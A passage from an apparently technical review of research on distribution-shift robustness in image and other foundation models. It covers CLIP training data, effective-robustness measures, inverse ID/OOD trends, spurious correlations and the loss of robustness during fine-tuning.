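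In a second set of runs, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2024) varied the ratio of photographs to renditions at each of several fixed dataset sizes. They plotted accuracy on photographs against accuracy on renditions and called the ratio whose point lay furthest from the origin the best. This criterion gives both accuracies equal weight, so a developer who expects mostly photographs would choose a different mixture.

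The paper gives inconsistent ranges for the best ratio of renditions to photographs, 1:3 to 1:1 in the text and 1:1 to 3:1 in the figure caption. The figure marks 1:1 more often than any other ratio. Its other marks, 2:1 and 3:1, fit the caption if the first number counts renditions and the text if it counts photographs. An equal mixture is the only recommendation that both ranges support. The team couldn't test it at 57 million images because they had only 16 million renditions, 28% of the total. A 28% share still did better on average than 23%.

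The team then added renditions to fixed sets of photographs. The more photographs a model had trained on, the fewer renditions it needed to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Adding only photographs also raised accuracy on renditions, but a small number of renditions helped more than a much larger number of photographs. Adding renditions slightly raised accuracy on photographs too, but the gains quickly diminished.

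This is the most encouraging result for broad pretraining in either study. Models trained on general data still needed examples from the new domain, but fewer of them. A model that can recognize dogs in photographs may need only a modest number of drawings to learn how drawings differ. This helps only if the training data contain some examples of the new domain or developers can collect them.

### How far the result extends

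The largest photograph-only dataset had 57 million images, while Meta's Perception Encoder learned from about 95 times as many. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2024) expect their findings to hold at larger scales because relative accuracy stayed flat over a fourteenfold range of dataset sizes. That is reasonable, but relative accuracy could still change beyond that range. They also trained only one small CLIP design, and rely on evidence from Fang and colleagues that design and training method make little difference to robustness.

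The experiment also covers only one pair of domains. The team chose it because people can recognise drawings easily and the difference between the domains is relatively easy to label. They expect similar results for other pairs, but left testing them to future work because the labelling is laborious.

The abstract's claim that training on web data "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization" is too broad, given some of the paper's own results. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, which consist of photographs, models trained only on photographs had the same effective robustness as models trained on ordinary LAION samples, so renditions in the training data did not produce the robustness gains on these datasets.

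Another kind of domain contamination could still have helped CLIP on ObjectNet. LAION-Natural may contain millions of casual photographs with odd angles and backgrounds like ObjectNet's. The 2023 study found that LAION's images were hardly more similar to ObjectNet's than ImageNet's were, but its similarity measure had also missed most of the effect of renditions. A cleaner test would be to remove every photograph of an object in an unusual position and retrain. That would require a classifier for unusual positions, which are much harder to separate from usual ones than sketches are from photographs.

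## Does the gain depend on which test set counts as in-distribution?

Most of the CLIP results above use ImageNet as the in-distribution (ID) test set. That suits a network trained on ImageNet, but CLIP was trained on captioned web images, so even the standard ImageNet test images come from a different source than its training data. Shi and colleagues showed in 2023 that which models look robust can depend on the choice of ID test set.

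### How the ranking reverses

Shi and colleagues compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC, the set of 15 million captioned Flickr images. They plotted accuracy on ImageNetV2, the OOD test, separately against accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on a new test set drawn from YFCC. YFCC has no category labels, so they labeled images by matching tags to category names, much as Fang and colleagues had, and held out 50 images for each of 451 categories.

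With ImageNet as the ID test set, the YFCC models' trend line lies above the ImageNet models' line except at very low accuracies, consistent with Fang and colleagues' finding. With YFCC as the ID test set, the order mostly reverses, and the ImageNet models look more robust.

This happens because models tend to do best on images from their own training source. A model trained on YFCC therefore has low ImageNet accuracy for its ability. The baseline then predicts a low OOD accuracy, which the model easily exceeds. A model trained on ImageNet benefits in the same way when the ID test set comes from YFCC.

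The same thing happens with CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images. On CIFAR-10.2, a later test set for it, models trained on ImageNet do better than models trained on CIFAR-10 with the same CIFAR-10 accuracy, but worse than those with the same ImageNet accuracy.

### Predicting from two accuracies

Shi and colleagues' remedy is to use one ID test for each training source. The usual baseline is a line that predicts OOD accuracy from a single ID accuracy. Theirs is a plane that predicts it from two, x and y:

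β(x, y) = expit( w_x · logit(x) + w_y · logit(y) + b ).

Effective robustness is again the OOD accuracy a model reaches beyond this prediction:

effective robustness = acc_ood − β(acc₁, acc₂).

To find the weights w_x and w_y and the intercept b, the team trained models on each source, on random fractions of each (5% to 50%), and on mixtures of the two. They fit one regression to all of these models, so neither source serves as the reference.

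In a made-up example with w_x = 0.6, w_y = 0.4 and b = −0.4, two models both get 75% on ImageNet. The one trained on ImageNet gets 40% on a LAION test, and the one trained on LAION gets 70%. The plane predicts 52.4% OOD accuracy for the ImageNet model and 64.5% for the LAION model. If both score exactly that, both have an effective robustness of zero, even though the LAION model's OOD accuracy is 12 points higher.

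### The results

The table shows results for 14 CLIP models that Shi and colleagues trained on LAION images. R² measures how well the baseline fits all 107 models trained on ImageNet, LAION or both.

| OOD test set | Effective robustness, one ID test | Effective robustness, two ID tests | R², one ID test | R², two ID tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1.42 | −0.03 | 0.992 | 0.999 |
| ImageNet-R | 9.48 | −0.65 | 0.216 | 0.982 |
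| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.71 | −1.10 | 0.281 | 0.937 |
| ObjectNet | 4.24 | 1.77 | 0.849 | 0.906 |
| Average | 5.96 | 0.00 | | |

For the YFCC models, the average falls from 2.59 to 0.77 points.

The one-test figures understate how far the LAION models are ahead of the ImageNet models. Shi and colleagues fitted the one-test line through all 107 models, so the LAION models pulled it upwards and the ImageNet models' effective robustness averaged −5.05. The difference between the two groups is therefore about 11 points on average and about 19 on ImageNet-R. With two in-distribution tests, the average difference disappears.

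For this mixed group of models, ImageNet accuracy alone does not predict accuracy on ImageNet-R, a test set of renditions, very well. Adding LAION accuracy as a second predictor brings the predictions to within about 1.3 points of the actual accuracy. It helps much less on ImageNetV2, where ImageNet accuracy already predicts well on its own.

### What the plane leaves unexplained

Shi and colleagues also tested models that other groups had trained and that were not used in the fit. Among the zero-shot models, OpenCLIP models trained on all 400 million pairs of LAION-400M had the most effective robustness left after accounting for two ID tests. On ImageNet-R, their effective robustness was 39.80 points with one ID test and 7.49 with two. The plane fitted to both ID tests thus accounts for about four fifths of their lead on ImageNet-R, and for all of it on ImageNet-Sketch, where effective robustness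 falls from 38.92 to −1.31.

One possible reason for the 7.49 points is that the fit doesn't extend well to these models. The LAION models used to fit the plane were ResNets trained on at most 15 million images, while the OpenCLIP models are vision transformers trained on about 27 times as many. The 7.49 points may also be an underestimate, because the OpenCLIP models very likely trained on the LAION test images. Those images come from a random sample of LAION-400M, and Shi and colleagues held them out only from their own training runs. Any memorisation would raise the OpenCLIP models' LAION accuracy, and with it the OOD accuracy that the plane predicts.

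SLIP, which combines CLIP's training with SimCLR's, kept an average gain of 3.19 points when trained on YFCC, with gains of 5.75 on ImageNet-R and 5.02 on ObjectNet. Shi and colleagues drew no firm conclusion, because SimCLR trains on altered images and the YFCC test set may therefore no longer match SLIP's training data.

### Does this refute the claim that data drive robustness?

Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models have no better effective robustness than standard classifiers, and they contrast this with the work of Fang and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues, who attributed a gain to the training data. But Shi and colleagues' results also indicate that training data matter more than the training method, so the two positions are closer than the contrast suggests. Once we know how well a model does on images from each source, it matters little whether it is a CLIP model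 or an ordinary classifier.

The LAION models' OOD accuracy also stays the same whichever baseline we use. But the result undermines the idea that CLIP has a general ability to cope with unfamiliar data that earlier models lacked. CLIP looks unusually robust when ImageNet is the in-distribution test set, while ImageNet models look unusually robust when YFCC is.

A harder problem is that the second ID test may remove the effect under study. Shi and colleagues built the LAION test by matching captions to category names, and they describe no step that filters out drawings. Renditions, such as drawings, make up at least 7.9% of LAION, so the test probably contains well over a thousand of them. Training on LAION teaches a model to recognise renditions, which raises its accuracy on both the LAION test and ImageNet-R. Comparing models at the same LAION test accuracy therefore hides part of the gain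 on ImageNet-R.

This can't be the full explanation, because a share of 8% can change LAION accuracy by at most 8 points. LAION accuracy is probably useful mainly because it indicates what a model was trained on. Every model in the fit was trained on ImageNet, LAION or a mixture of the two, so among models with the same ImageNet accuracy, higher LAION accuracy mostly means more LAION data in training. The regression's predictions can therefore reflect the effect of training on whatever LAION contains, including drawings.

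A model trained only on LAION's photographs would help settle this. In the 2024 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, such models matched ordinary LAION models on photographs but not on renditions. Since most of the LAION test images are presumably photographs, a photograph-trained model should do nearly as well on that test as an ordinary one. The plane would then predict nearly the same ImageNet-R accuracy for both, and the photograph-trained model would fall far short of that prediction. Shi and colleagues didn't train such a model. If I'm right about how it would perform, a model's accuracy on its training source isn't enough to predict its OOD accuracy, and we also need to know which kinds of images it learned from.

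### The limits that Shi and colleagues name

The method requires knowing what every model trained on, which rules out OpenAI's original CLIP and other models with private data. Each added training source needs its own test set and many more models for the fit, so Shi and colleagues compared only two sources at a time. They also assume that the ID test sets resemble each other much more than they resemble the OOD sets. That assumption is reasonable for ImageNet and YFCC but weaker for LAION, because LAION includes drawings. They say it is unclear whether the usual OOD test sets are still OOD for models trained on such large collections.

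For models trained on the same data, they suggest using the plane alongside the one-test measure, because the two can rank models differently. For LAION models on ImageNetV2, the rank correlation between the two measures is −0.49, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse.

The one-test measure remains in use. Crabbé and colleagues mention Shi and colleagues' study, but measure effective robustness against ImageNet.

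### When better ID accuracy goes with worse OOD accuracy

Both measures work only if OOD accuracy varies predictably with ID accuracy, at least among models trained on the same data. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked for cases where OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises.

The main example is Camelyon17, where a model must detect tumours in tissue slides and the OOD test uses slides from a new hospital. Teney and colleagues took ten networks that differed only in their random starting point, froze all but the last layer of each, and retrained that layer for one to ten passes through the data. Within almost every network, longer training raised ID accuracy slightly and lowered OOD accuracy. They then trained 24 last layers at a time with a penalty for relying on the same features, which produced a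 wider range of models and made the pattern much clearer. OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a point and then fell.

Earlier studies could have missed this inverse trend because of the models they chose. When Teney and colleagues plotted all ten networks together and kept only the models trained for ten passes, the trend disappeared. The points instead formed a vertical line, with similar ID accuracy and widely varying OOD accuracy, as an earlier large study had reported. Picking the version of each model with the best ID accuracy causes the same problem, since it discards the models that would show a trade-off. Inverse trends also appeared, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets.

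For example, suppose a model predicts a number y from a reliable feature, with a mean squared error of 1 both ID and OOD. We then add a spurious feature equal to y plus noise, with a noise variance of 0.25 in the training data and 9 in the OOD data. The best linear model for the training data relies heavily on the new feature, which cuts its ID error to 0.2 but raises its OOD error to 5.8. Teney and colleagues prove a general version of this result for linear regression, provided the noise changes enough between the two settings.

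They sort the patterns found in practice by the size of the shift, though they call the ordering informal.

| Shift | Pattern across models | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Rising line | Features that help on ID data also help on OOD data |
| Larger | Vertical line or no clear trend | The training data don't determine which features the model should use |
| Larger | Falling line | Features that help on ID data mislead on OOD data |
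| Extreme | Flat line at low OOD accuracy | Almost nothing the model learned carries over |

Teney and colleagues doubt that more data alone would stop OOD accuracy from falling as ID accuracy rises, since a larger sample from a biased source has the same bias. They don't know how common this pattern is. Their main experiment retrains only the last layer. Other methods that add knowledge about the task have done better on both the ID and OOD tests of Camelyon17.

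On a dataset like this, effective robustness is hard to interpret. The baseline would depend on how long the ordinary models had trained. If the baseline sloped downwards, a model could gain effective robustness by raising its ID accuracy while its OOD accuracy stayed the same.

### Noisy labels

Sanyal and colleagues identified one set of conditions that turns the trend negative. In one experiment, they trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was below five. Each digit's colour predicted the answer less reliably in the OOD test than in the training data. They also made some of the training labels wrong and trained each network until it fitted every label. With few wrong labels, ID and OOD accuracy rose together, but with many, models with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy.

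They repeated this with more than 400 models on satellite images whose location was a spurious clue to the label, with half of the labels subject to noise. The trend was negative for models that had memorised all the noisy labels. It was positive without label noise, so spurious clues alone weren't enough to reverse it. It was also positive, though weaker, when they stopped training early or otherwise kept the models from memorising everything.

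In their explanation, a model can memorise a wrong label only by using features that have nothing to do with the task. Those features do little harm on ID data, but they can change under a shift and alter the prediction. More data doesn't necessarily help, because it also brings more wrong labels to memorise. In a simulation with a linear model, a larger noisy dataset raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy.

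Web captions are noisy too, so this could matter for models like CLIP. But the reversal requires near-complete memorisation, and a model trained on hundreds of millions of pairs probably does not memorise that much.

### Averages that hide failing groups

OOD accuracy can also rise with ID accuracy across a whole test set while falling on a subset of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which OOD examples each model got right. They then used an algorithm to search for the subset of examples on which OOD accuracy was most negatively correlated with ID accuracy. The table lists the largest subsets with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

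| OOD data | Examples | Largest subset with an inverse trend | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments (toxic or not) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (everyday objects) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
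| PACS (objects, tested on sketches) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the whole OOD set and −0.60 on the subset. The signs can differ because large gains on a few patients can outweigh small losses on many. For example, if a better model gains 20 points on a quarter of the patients and loses 4 points on the rest, its average rises by 2 points.

A search for bad subsets will tend to find some, so the controls matter. Salaudeen and colleagues chose each subset using one group of models and measured the correlation on others. The result held when the two groups had different network designs. Random subsets kept the positive trend, and the correlation was near zero on the examples that models most often got wrong, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the finding. The method doesn't always find a large subset, as the results on PACS show.

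The evidence that the subsets are meaningful groups is weaker. In the X-ray subset, 68% of patients had a label for other conditions of the lung lining, modestly more than the 61% overall. AI-generated descriptions of what set the subsets apart were inconsistent, so a doctor couldn't easily tell which patients are at risk. The 2025 preprint says that the positive trend is "often" an artifact of averaging, while the published abstract says that it "can be".

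Zero-shot vision-language models did not show the inverse trend on the same subsets, where their correlations ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness, because these models were not deliberately trained on either set of images. Both sets may be OOD for them, or both may have been in their web data. The same problem applies to Shi and colleagues' comparison.

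Accuracy can hide failures even within a group. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports a medical classifier with 89% accuracy on men with a high body mass index. The classifier detected only about 10% of the men who had the condition, an estimate with a wide margin of error. Its accuracy was high because few of the men had the condition (about 7%, judging by the other figures).

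Some of these failures are fixable once someone finds the affected examples. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) studied Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background usually predicts the type of bird. He slightly altered the training images and looked for those where a fully trained model changed its answer. These tended to be exceptions, such as a water bird on land, which the model had memorised individually. Giving them more weight in training raised accuracy on the worst group from 57.3% to 80.8%, close to the 85.8% possible with correct group labels.

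Such a fix is much harder to check when a group is tiny. In all but one of the datasets in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), the smallest groups had only two examples. Trying many settings could produce a model that got both right by luck, and validation scores were consistently higher than test scores.

Methods that estimate OOD accuracy without labels don't solve this either. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that they fail when the groups in the data come from a strong spurious correlation. When the groups were the seven object categories of PACS, the methods ranked models fairly well, with average rank correlations of 0.64 to 0.79.

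## Which shifts does broad pretraining fail to help with?

Pretraining can make the same models much more robust to one shift but barely more robust to another. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) compares 55 pretrained models fine-tuned on ImageNet with a baseline of 78 models trained on ImageNet from scratch. Some of the pretrained models had substantial effective robustness on ImageNet-Sketch, but none had more than 1.80 points on ImageNetV2, even though the largest had a billion parameters and was pretrained on two billion image-text pairs.

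Cohen-Wang and colleagues offer a rule of thumb that pretraining helps with extrapolation but not with biases in the fine-tuning data. A model must extrapolate when the test data contain something the fine-tuning data lacked, such as night-time scenes when all the fine-tuning photographs were taken in daytime. A biased dataset might instead have 90% of its cats indoors and 90% of its dogs outdoors. A model fine-tuned on it may rely on the setting and misclassify a cat in a garden, even though the data include some outdoor cats.

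### Why fine-tuning brings a bias back

The rule started from a result about logistic regression, a simple classifier that multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and adds up the results. Each training step changes the weights by some combination of the training inputs. If a feature is zero in every training input, its weight never changes. Cohen-Wang and colleagues prove that training ends at

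w = w_task + w_start⊥,

where w_task depends only on the task data, and w_start⊥ is the part of the starting weights that points in directions absent from the task data. Pretraining sets the starting weights, so it can affect only the second term.

Suppose the features are the animal's shape, whether the setting is indoors, and how dark the picture is, which is zero in every daytime photograph. If pretraining gave darkness a sensible weight, fine-tuning on daytime photographs leaves that weight unchanged, and the model does better at night. But even if pretraining had taught the model to ignore the setting, fine-tuning on the biased photographs would give the setting the same weight as training from scratch would.

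The proof covers only linear models trained until they stop improving, so the team also tested neural networks on four shifts made from ImageNet. Two shifts added nothing new to the test images. In one, a colour tint was correlated with the label in training but not in testing, and in the other, the category frequencies changed. The remaining two used upside-down images and tints absent from training. After fine-tuning, CLIP and another pretrained model had close to zero effective robustness on the first two shifts and significant effective robustness on the other two. Varying the strength of the biases didn't change this.

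Natural shifts usually mix both problems. The team therefore trained a classifier to tell ImageNet images from those in a shifted test set, and used it to split the test set into images that could plausibly come from ImageNet and images that couldn't. On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, pretrained models had much higher effective robustness on the second group. On ImageNetV2, they had little on either group, perhaps because its images are harder but not unfamiliar.

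A biased dataset needs a different remedy. In CelebA, a set of face photographs, 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, so a model can use gender to guess hair colour. A CLIP model fine-tuned on the whole dataset was hardly more robust than models trained from scratch. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on just 64 images, pairing photographs of women with copies in which only the hair colour differed. This model had high accuracy and high effective robustness, although it saw no men during fine-tuning. Models trained from scratch on such pairs needed many more examples to reach a similar accuracy. Pretraining seems to have let the model extrapolate from women to men, while the edited pairs removed the bias.

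A similar combination worked on satellite photographs, where the test images came from later years and some regions were rare in the training data. Fine-tuning CLIP and rebalancing the regions each improved robustness. They corrected errors on mostly different images, and using both worked best.

Broad pretraining sometimes helps only partly. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) tested ImageNet classifiers pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger dataset with separate categories for some misleading objects, such as the bird feeders that appear with hummingbirds. These classifiers relied less on the misleading objects, but still relied on them significantly for several categories.

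### Biases in the pretraining data

Zero-shot CLIP avoids biases from fine-tuning, but its web training data can also be biased. To look for such biases, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built a test set called CounterAnimal in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*. They collected 300 to 800 recent photographs per animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife observations, then removed poor images and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They ran one CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, on each combination of animal and background, and kept the 45 animals whose accuracy varied by more than 5 points between backgrounds. For each animal, photographs with the highest-accuracy background became the "easy" group and those with the lowest-accuracy background became the "hard" group, giving 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones. The model recognised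 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures in the sky but 41.8% in trees.

Every CLIP model tested did worse on the hard group, and most had larger drops than ImageNet models. The table shows some of the results. Its last column, which isn't from the paper, estimates effective robustness from a line fitted, on the logit scale, to the 15 ImageNet models that Wang and colleagues list.

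| Network and training data | Easy | Hard | Drop | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, LAION-400M (used to select the photographs) | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 | −9.9 |
| ViT-B/32, LAION-2B | 72.9 | 48.7 | 24.2 | −6.0 |
| ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | 73.2 | 53.2 | 20.0 | −1.9 |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 | −2.9 |
| ViT-bigG/14, LAION-2B | 87.6 | 77.0 | 10.6 | −1.5 |
| ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B (strictly filtered) | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 | −1.6 |
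| ViT-L/14, DFN-2B (strictly filtered) | 90.8 | 80.6 | 10.2 | −3.7 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 85.0 | 75.0 | 10.0 | +1.1 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that larger networks and better-filtered data reduce the problem, while more data alone doesn't. They are right about accuracy, since larger models and those trained on better-filtered data get more of the hard photographs right. Wang and colleagues also report that their conclusions hold for effective robustness, but by the rough estimate in the table, most of the smaller drops are what we would expect from higher accuracy. From ViT-B/16 to the much larger ViT-bigG/14, the drop halves but effective robustness hardly changes.

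The selection procedure also exaggerates CLIP's weakness, much as ImageNet-A exaggerates ResNet-50's. The CLIP model used to select the photographs has the worst effective robustness, followed by others with the same network design. The 17 CLIP models with other designs average only about 2 points below the ImageNet line. These results are good evidence that CLIP has no advantage here, but weak evidence that it is worse than ImageNet models.

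Backgrounds may not explain all of the drop. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) cut the animals out of the CounterAnimal photographs and placed them on plain grey. For a CLIP ViT-L/14, the drop shrank only from 15.0 to 8.5 points, and they suggest that the hard photographs are harder to classify even without their backgrounds. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) also argues that a fall in accuracy doesn't by itself show reliance on the background.

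More direct tests show that CLIP uses backgrounds. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested the same birds on different backgrounds, and OpenAI's CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land. CLIP may still rely on backgrounds less than other models do. *From What to How* (2025) found it more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers, but much worse with ambiguous category names, such as "crane", and with text inside images.

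Wang and colleagues also prove that contrastive training can fail to protect against a strong spurious correlation, which seems to contradict the theorem by Xue and colleagues. The two results differ mainly in how strong the background signal is. In the earlier cow example, where the background is as strong a signal as the animal, the contrastive model correctly classifies 69% of cows in car parks. Wang and colleagues consider backgrounds at least 1.5 times as strong as the animal. Their formula limits accuracy on those cows to 50% when the background is 1.5 times as strong, and to about 31% when it is twice as strong. In a small experiment with coloured backgrounds, they found that fine-tuning CLIP on captions that named the background colour made it no more robust than ordinary fine-tuning did.

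### Noise, rotation and pose

Most shifted test sets measure only one size of shift. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) added random noise to MNIST's handwritten digits at ten increasing levels. They trained networks on clean digits and the mildest noise, using ordinary training and more than 20 methods meant to improve generalisation. The networks that did best at level 4 lost an average of more than 10 points of accuracy at level 5. The ordinarily trained ResNet-50 that did best at level 4 got 97.4% there, 84.0% at level 5 and 54.8% at level 6. Li and colleagues think such networks rely on small local details, which stop being useful once the noise is strong enough to hide them.

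Robustness to a strong shift doesn't guarantee robustness to a milder one. Adding very noisy digits to the training data made networks robust to all the milder noise levels, but adding strongly rotated digits could lower accuracy on slightly rotated ones.

Li and colleagues then froze CLIP models, trained a new last layer for them on clean digits, and compared them with networks trained entirely on digits. Both were about equally accurate without noise. At the mildest noise level, the CLIP ResNet-50 lost over 40 points more accuracy than the digit-trained networks. When the digits were rotated, CLIP was slightly worse for mild to moderate shifts but much better for strong ones.

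They suspect that CLIP handles rotation better because its training data contain many rotated objects but very few images with this kind of noise. They didn't measure how common either is. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the pretraining data, because all of the other networks' layers could be adapted to digits, but only one of CLIP's could. In a further test on 15 bird species, models pretrained on ImageNet handled noise and low resolution better than CLIP, but the species came from ImageNet, so those models had already trained on them.

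If their guess is right, Cohen-Wang and colleagues' rule needs the added condition that pretraining can help with a new kind of variation only if it taught the model something useful about that variation. By the rule alone, pretraining should help with noisy digits, because they are new relative to clean ones and so require extrapolation. In the logistic regression example, fine-tuning doesn't change the weight on darkness, whether pretraining set it well or badly.

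Unusual poses are another weakness of CLIP models. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024) measured effective robustness separately for ten visual factors. CLIP models were more robust than other ImageNet models on six, including colour, shape and texture, but less robust on pose and on partial views of an object. CLIP's high score on ObjectNet doesn't show that it handles poses well, because ObjectNet varies other factors too. CLIP models trained on Wikipedia images were more robust on pose and background than those trained on LAION, but less robust on shape.

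### Tabular data and physics

Similar limits appear outside vision. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine models that read a table of labelled examples and predict labels for new rows without further training. The tasks were predicting loan repayment, lead levels in children's blood, and voting. Models listed as pretrained on real tables had the highest average OOD score, an AUC of about 0.79. They also had the largest average gap between ID and OOD scores, 0.019, compared with 0.015 for mixed pretraining data and 0.012 for synthetic data. Loza and colleagues conclude that real data improved accuracy generally but didn't make the models more robust.

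The evidence for this is limited. The paper uses only three datasets, has no results on the voting data for two of the models, and includes only one model with mixed pretraining. It also counts TabFM, a Google model, among those pretrained on real data, but describes it as having learned from synthetic tables.

Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?*, ran a much larger test on models that forecast how a physical system, such as a wave or a fluid, changes over time. They used eight equations, five network designs and three training sets of the same size. The training sets contained the same three kinds of conditions in different proportions, from mostly simple to mostly complex. The tests varied how much the system changed between frames and how complex its starting state was, including values outside the training range.

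The table compares the simple and complex mixtures. "Damage" is a model's error divided by its error on the conditions it trained on, averaged over models and equations.

| Test conditions | Error, simple mixture | Error, complex mixture | Damage, simple mixture | Damage, complex mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 0.240 | 0.224 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| New combinations of familiar values | 0.298 | 0.283 | 2.46 | 2.77 |
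| New amount of change between frames | 0.436 | 0.424 | 4.33 | 4.98 |
| New complexity of starting state | 0.304 | 0.288 | 2.40 | 2.66 |
| Both new | 0.429 | 0.416 | 4.36 | 4.96 |

The complex mixture lowered error everywhere on average, but most on familiar conditions, so damage rose. Compared with an even mixture, it cut error by 9.5% on fast-changing systems with complex starting states but raised it by 7.6% on slow-changing, simple ones. A few extreme cases inflate the damage figures. With the even mixture, damage from a new amount of change averaged 4.8, but the median was 1.9.

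Pretraining had equally uneven effects. Compared with training the same network from scratch, it increased error in 15 of the 40 combinations of network and equation. One network's error fell by 38% on one equation and rose by 199% on another. The second equation was the easiest for most networks, so the 199% rise may be small in absolute terms.

### What the failures have in common

In most of these cases, the model didn't learn from the data which features to rely on under the shift, and more of the same data didn't help. A larger sample of CelebA would still have few blond men. The physics mixtures gave more weight to some conditions but added none outside the original range, so it's unsurprising that the largest gaps remained.

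The remedy depends on the cause. Biased task data can override what a model learned in pretraining, but in CelebA, 64 well-chosen images were enough to fix this. Filtering biased pretraining data has so far raised accuracy without clearly improving effective robustness. If the pretraining data lack the relevant variation, developers have to add examples of it. Li and colleagues found that adding mildly noisy images when training the last layer could make pretrained models much more robust to noise.

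These problems also differ in how easy they are to find. Developers can inspect a task dataset and count how many blond men it contains. Finding a bias in billions of web images took a purpose-built test set, CounterAnimal, and researchers still disagree about how much of the accuracy drop on it is due to backgrounds. Missing variation is the hardest to find, because someone has to think of the variation before they can test for it.

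## What does fine-tuning do to the gain?

CLIP's gains are largest when people use it zero-shot, but developers usually train a pretrained model further before they deploy it. A hospital might fine-tune an image model on its own scans, and companies train chatbots on example answers and then reward good replies. This extra training can reduce robustness. In OpenAI's 2021 tests, fitting a linear classifier to ImageNet raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy from 76.2% to 85.4%, but lowered its average accuracy on the five shifted sets from 73.3% to 71.8%.

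### Effective robustness rises, then falls

In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021), Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues measured effective robustness after every pass through the fine-tuning data. They took six standard networks pretrained on ImageNet, including AlexNet and ResNet-50, fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10, and tested them on CIFAR-10.1, a re-collected version of the CIFAR-10 test set. They also took Google's BiT networks, large ResNets pretrained on up to 300 million JFT images, fine-tuned them on ImageNet, and tested them on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet.

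In every case, the pretrained networks' effective robustness rose, peaked partway through fine-tuning and then declined. Networks that started from random weights had no significant effective robustness at any point. By the end of fine-tuning, the pretrained networks had lost all of it on ImageNetV2, but a BiT network still had some on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet.

ID and OOD accuracy both kept rising while effective robustness declined. The line that Andreassen and colleagues fitted for ImageNetV2 predicts 57.2% OOD accuracy for an ordinary model with 70% on ImageNet, and 68.8% for one with 80%. If a pretrained model's ImageNetV2 accuracy rose from 62% to 69.5% as its ImageNet accuracy rose from 70% to 80%, it would gain 7.5 points of OOD accuracy, but its effective robustness would fall from 4.8 points to 0.7.

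The peak was higher for larger networks and for larger, more varied pretraining sets. A BiT network never trained on ImageNet classified ImageNet pictures through a hand-made mapping between JFT's categories and ImageNet's. It had about as much effective robustness as zero-shot CLIP, though its ImageNet accuracy was about 5 points lower. So part of CLIP's advantage in 2021 may have come from skipping the fine-tuning its competitors went through.

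Andreassen and colleagues couldn't find a way to keep the gain. In one attempt, they tested whether the network was losing it by forgetting its pretraining. A ResNet-18's ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39% during fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. Mixing ImageNet images into the fine-tuning data kept that accuracy at 63% but didn't increase effective robustness.

### How fine-tuning distorts features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, proposed a mechanism, which they worked out for a network with two linear layers. The first layer, B, turns an input x into features, and the second, called the head, combines the features into a prediction:

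f(x) = vᵀBx.

Pretraining supplies B. The head v is new, so it starts at zero or at random values. Developers can then train only the head (linear probing) or both layers (full fine-tuning).

In full fine-tuning, each training example changes B by a multiple of

v · (y − f(x)) · xᵀ.

As in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' logistic regression, fine-tuning doesn't change what pretraining learned about directions absent from the training data. This causes a problem in a two-layer model, because one head has to serve both the features that changed and those that didn't.

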